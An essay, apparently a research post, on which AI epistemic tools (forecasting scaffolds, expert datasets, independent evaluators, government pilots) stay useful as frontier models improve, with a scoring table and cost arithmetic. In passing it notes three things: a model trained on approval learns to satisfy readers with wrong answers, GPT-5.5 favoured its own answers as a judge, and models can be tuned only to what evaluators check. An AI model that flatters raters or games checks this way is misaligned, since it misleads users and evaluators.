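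In chess, one of Sutton's examples, most researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive search through possible moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computation outperformed systems that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

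A forecasting scaffold can resemble those early chess programs. If it tells a model to find a base rate, list the arguments on each side and then adjust, it encodes how good human forecasters think. Finnveden expects future forecasting systems to drop such fixed steps, though the systems may still look up base rates when that helps.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that scaffolds did not consistently matter less for stronger models, although Starace had predicted that they would. That decline would be expected if scaffolds were becoming obsolete, as hand-built chess programs did. The study ran five models with three scaffolds on assistant tasks that need web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 6 for GPT-5.5.

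The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting the failed runs as wrong answers halves it. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and reasoning may be what lets a strong model manage without a scaffold.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) found a lasting benefit in a different setting, ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. An agent organised specially for these games scored higher than a general coding agent, even with GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had no extra information about the rules. When Rodionov let a short script decide when to restart a lost game, the general agent made up roughly 34% to 60% of the difference. A few lines of code can evidently still help a strong model, but a competitor could copy them quickly.

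AI systems can also write scaffolds themselves. In *Meta-Harness*, Haldar describes a loop in which Claude Code reads the files from earlier runs, works out what went wrong and rewrites the scaffold. The rewritten scaffolds beat the strongest hand-built ones in text classification, mathematics and coding. *AutoScaffold* (2026) applies the idea to training. A teacher model writes hints and partial solutions for a student model, without human design or review, and withdraws them once the student no longer needs them. Scaffolds may therefore stay useful long after people need to write them.

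Some makers of forecasting bots already doubt that elaborate scaffolds are worth the effort. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* argues that many of the easy improvements end up built into the models. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* (2026), several makers reported doing worse after they added complexity, and many thought that finding and digesting information mattered more than prompting. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that prize winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other entrants. These are survey answers and correlations, but they suggest that toolmakers should work next on better sources rather than more scaffolding.

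### What becomes scarce when AI builds the tools

In 2026 Forethought asked what would limit epistemic tools once AI does much of the research and engineering. Builders will need computing power, people who adopt and trust the tools, and a way to judge whether the tools' answers are correct. Judging correctness is fairly easy for forecasts but very hard for work such as philosophical clarification. Readers may find a clarification satisfying when it is wrong, and a model trained on their approval would get better at satisfying them.

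A small nonprofit can't outspend a frontier developer on computing power, so its best opportunities are in trust, adoption and judgement. Human judgement takes up a larger share of the budget as software gets cheaper to build. For example, if automation cuts a tool's engineering cost from $90,000 to $9,000 while expert ratings still cost $10,000, the ratings go from a tenth of the total to more than half.

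Models aren't yet a good replacement for those ratings. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers from four AI systems without knowing which system wrote them, then gave AI judges the same task. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians'. Combining several AI judges still gave a correlation close to zero. These correlations are rough because there were only four systems to rank. Two physicians who saw the same pair of answers also agreed only about three-quarters of the time.

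Forethought's argument favours four kinds of work, though each could still lose its value: gathering data that takes calendar time to accumulate, evaluating companies' models independently, keeping records that anyone can audit, and working inside institutions that adopt technology slowly.

### Data that takes calendar time

Some data takes time to accumulate however much AI labour is available, and some will be impossible to collect later. Forethought suggests collecting people's judgements about what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' internal discussions so that future systems can learn how the work is done. Finnveden wants experiments on which arguments, and which ways of using AI, lead people towards the truth. Researchers may one day be able to test AI systems on old questions by training them only on old text, but people recruited in 2028 will already know what happened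 in 2027.

A company that wants a project's dataset can buy a licence or pay the same experts to do the work again. If the company trains on the data and its assistant gives better advice, the project has achieved its aim, provided the company wouldn't have collected the data anyway. But an exclusive licence could keep the data from everyone else. The experts' judgements can also go out of date, and if models come to judge better than the experts did, training on the experts' answers could make the models' judgement worse than it would otherwise be.

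A team that also wants to use its dataset as a test has to keep part of it private from the start, so that models can't train on the answers.

Data can outlast the product built around it. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER used AI to search more than 50,000 defence policy documents. CDAO (2026), the Pentagon office responsible for AI, announced that it would close the application in June and move its data to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. Users lost the specialised interface, but the data moved to a platform with a much larger audience, which more than 1.6 million people had used in its first six months.

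### Evaluations and public records

Feng and colleagues' main result shows why buyers need independent evaluators. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on accuracy and four other measures. But the questions came mostly from OpenEvidence's users, and the company generated the surveys and emailed them to the physicians. The researchers had agreed the plan with the company beforehand and released the data. When they also tried questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenEvidence had not supplied, the tool still came first, but its accuracy margin fell from 25 points to 14.

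Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. In the version published in *Nature Medicine*, GPT scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare scenarios and OpenEvidence scored 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians, so the difference between exam questions and clinical practice can't explain the whole disagreement. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports a lack of independent evaluations and of real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes. A hospital choosing between them would have good reason to listen to an evaluator that neither side funds or supplies.

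Such an evaluator can become useless if developers learn its test. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a model tuned for one kind of coding agent. The tuned model did better than the untuned one inside that agent, but no better when both had to write missing code without the agent. A developer could similarly train an assistant to be careful only about the kinds of claims an evaluator checks. Private questions that change regularly make such training harder. The evaluator also depends on access, which a company can limit by refusing to share usage data or by providing a model too late to be tested before release.

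Public records are harder to game if each entry shows the claim, the evidence, who made the judgement and any later correction. Forethought wants people to be able to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust by inspecting these records. It thinks automation makes this more urgent for tools that track misinformation. Building them has required good editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Automation relies more on computing power, which is more evenly available, so less careful groups will soon be able to build convincing trackers too.

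Competitors can't quickly reproduce an archive with ten years of corrections, which gives an established record-keeper some protection. A partisan donor or a badly handled mistake could still damage it. A company could also show a weaker record to far more people, most of whom may never compare the two. Forethought points out that some tool will gain the advantage of being first in any case, so careful builders who hold back may leave that advantage to others.

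### Institutions that adopt slowly

Governments look like a good place for small teams to stay ahead of frontier companies. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025) reported that only 28% of British civil servants felt confident using AI at work. A small team that works alongside officials, learns their procedures and handles their security rules could help them well before they would adopt a general assistant on their own.

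Britain's Incubator for AI, a government team, did roughly this with Redbox, a secure chatbot. According to the team's *Insights* page, Redbox served more than 6,000 civil servants before the team retired it in late 2025. By then departments could buy something similar. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, reported that the tax authority was starting with 32,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot and planned to have 50,000 in 2026. Slow adoption had delayed Microsoft, but once the tax authority decided to buy, Copilot reached five times as many people in that one department as Redbox had across government.

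Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the government closed Redbox and three other pilots. According to a minister's letter, newer, widely available platforms had overtaken several of them. The government kept Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records.

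Consult and Extract each do one laborious job, and the incubator has measured how well they do it. In a consultation on disability benefits, human reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. The incubator estimates that Extract halves the time local authorities spend creating digital records, although a person still has to check each one. The incubator evaluated its own tools, but its results give a minister specific benefits to weigh before closing them.

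Specialisation alone wasn't enough to save a tool, as the government also closed Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, and Medguard, which supported pharmacists. The minister said the government chose which tools to keep based on their public impact, so a tool's survival may depend as much on its sponsor's priorities as on whether Copilot can do the job.

The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox and renamed it DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department moved from a blank chat window to tools for particular tasks, such as checking the argument and evidence in a submission to a minister. The department is also working on a planner for trade negotiations. Officials there say generic AI falls short on such tasks. That may be true today, but a general assistant with access to the same files and good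 instructions could probably check a submission too.

### Five projects on the same criteria

The scores in the table are illustrative judgements of the evidence, from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). The first two criteria are Finnveden's tests. "Scarce inputs" covers trust, adoption, calendar time and ways to judge correctness. "Hard to replace" covers how hard it would be for a company to buy, copy or displace the finished work. Durability is the lowest of these four scores, because one serious weakness can erase a project. "Useful soon" doesn't count towards it.

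| Project | Better models won't do it | Companies won't do it | Scarce inputs | Hard to replace | Durability | Useful soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature-search interface | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Forecasting scaffold | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Dataset of expert judgements | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Independent truthfulness evaluator | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool built with one government office | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

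The literature-search interface is a poor choice because frontier developers are already improving both the search and the interface, and general agents could read even paywalled papers once they had a library login. The forecasting scaffold is a slightly better choice because scaffolds still improve strong models, but hobbyists can build good ones in a few days.

The evaluator scores 5 for lack of competition because a company can't evaluate itself independently, however good its models become. It scores only 3 for surviving better models because AI will do more and more of the checking, and the evaluator's remaining advantages will be its reputation and its freedom to publish.

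The score for the government tool depends most on what the team builds. A general chat window like Redbox would score 1 on both of Finnveden's tests. A tool like Consult, with a narrow job and published evaluations, might score 3 for being hard to replace, which would raise its durability score to 3 as well.

Someone else could reasonably change many of these scores by a point. The interface's place below the dataset and the evaluator is fairly secure, because it would need two more points on every criterion to match either one. But the scores measure durability rather than value, and a careful dataset that lasts for decades still achieves nothing if no developer trains on it.

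### The case for short-lived work

The projects that score lowest for durability can help soonest. If a government has to decide on AI rules in four months, a forecasting scaffold that officials can use next week will help with that decision more than a dataset that won't be ready for two years.

Short-lived work also leaves people with skills. Finnveden thinks those who build a tool for today's models may be quicker to improve later ones. The benefit is greatest if they learn something general, such as how officials ask questions or which errors officials miss, rather than how to work around one model's quirks, which will soon be useless knowledge.

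A large organisation can also learn what to buy from an early tool. The US Air Force launched a chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024. It had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 before the Air Force closed it at the end of 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. In the magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, a spokesperson said that data on how people used it had informed the wider plan that led to its replacement, GenAI.mil. An Air Force spokesperson would be expected to describe a closed project this way, and the Pentagon might well have bought a general platform anyway. Still, 700,000 users are good evidence of demand, and the Pentagon had that evidence before it launched GenAI.mil.

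Redbox left working software as well. The trade department had its own version running within a month in 2024, with the help of shared code and seconded staff. A team that expects its tool to be short-lived can publish the code, document what users needed and keep any data it has permission to reuse. These steps take little work at the start, but are easy to forget if left to the last month of a grant.

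### Working inside a frontier company

If computing power and access to the newest models come to matter most, some epistemic tools may be easiest to build at a frontier developer. Staff there can try unreleased models and plan around improvements that outsiders learn about months later. They can also argue for spending computing power on better forecasts or policy analysis when other teams want it for coding. Finnveden's main worry is that current models may not yet be good enough to help much, or may need a lot of tedious preparation that won't carry over to the next generation.

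The value of taking a job at a frontier company also depends on what would happen otherwise. If the company would have hired an equally good person to do the same work, the new employee adds little by working there rather than elsewhere. The case for joining is stronger when nobody at the company is working on the problem and the new employee has a realistic chance of getting a team, a budget and a way to get their work into the product.

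Joining also means giving up independence. An employer can usually decide what its staff publish, move them to more urgent work or cancel their project. Employees may own shares, which gives them a reason to hope that unflattering results are wrong. Even a scrupulous employee would struggle to persuade outsiders that a favourable report on the company's model is impartial.

Outsiders can criticise a company freely but may lack the facts, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows, while an insider may see everything and publish little. Access probably matters more than independence for a forecasting product or a research assistant. An evaluator's value comes mostly from its independence, so joining a company would destroy the project, even if the aim was to help it.

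As a middle course, Finnveden suggests that a company could give an outside team privileged access to its models. The team should settle in advance whether it may publish unfavourable results and what happens to its access if it does.

### When to build, wait, join or stop

A team should begin by giving a few intended users the best general assistant, the same sources and a day of help setting it up. If they do the job about as well as they would with the proposed tool, and general models are unlikely to lose that ability, the team should stop work on the tool. It may still be able to help those users without a product, such as through training or a good set of instructions.

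If the tool would help, where to work on it depends on whether the work needs access or independence. Someone who needs unreleased models, large amounts of computing power or a place in a product with millions of users should consider joining a frontier company, unless the company would get the work done just as soon without them. Someone whose results matter because the company doesn't control those results should stay outside it.

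For work that can be done outside frontier companies, whether to build now or wait depends on how valuable it is to have the tool earlier. Suppose a team could build a tool in six months with 24 staff-months of work. If the team waits a year, coding agents cut the work to 4 staff-months, and the tool is ready after month 13. Building now gives seven more months of use but takes 20 more staff-months.

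If the tool adds 60 units a month after allowing for substitutes, those seven months are worth 420 units. If the team's other work produces 25 units per staff-month, the 20 staff-months are worth 500, and the team should wait. But if a government will make an important decision over two of the seven months, and good reasoning matters five times as much during those two months, the gain rises to 900 units and the team should build now.

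While waiting, teams can follow Forethought's recommendation to document examples of good work and redesign processes so that AI can take over parts of them later. They can also start collecting data that can only be gathered over time, since a coding agent won't be able to make up for a year of missing records.

A team that builds a tool should decide in advance what would make it stop. After each major model release, it can repeat the comparison with a general assistant on a fresh set of real tasks. If the tool no longer gives its users better results, and they don't need it for independence, privacy or a reliable record, the team should move them to the general product, pass on the data and spend its remaining money on something else.
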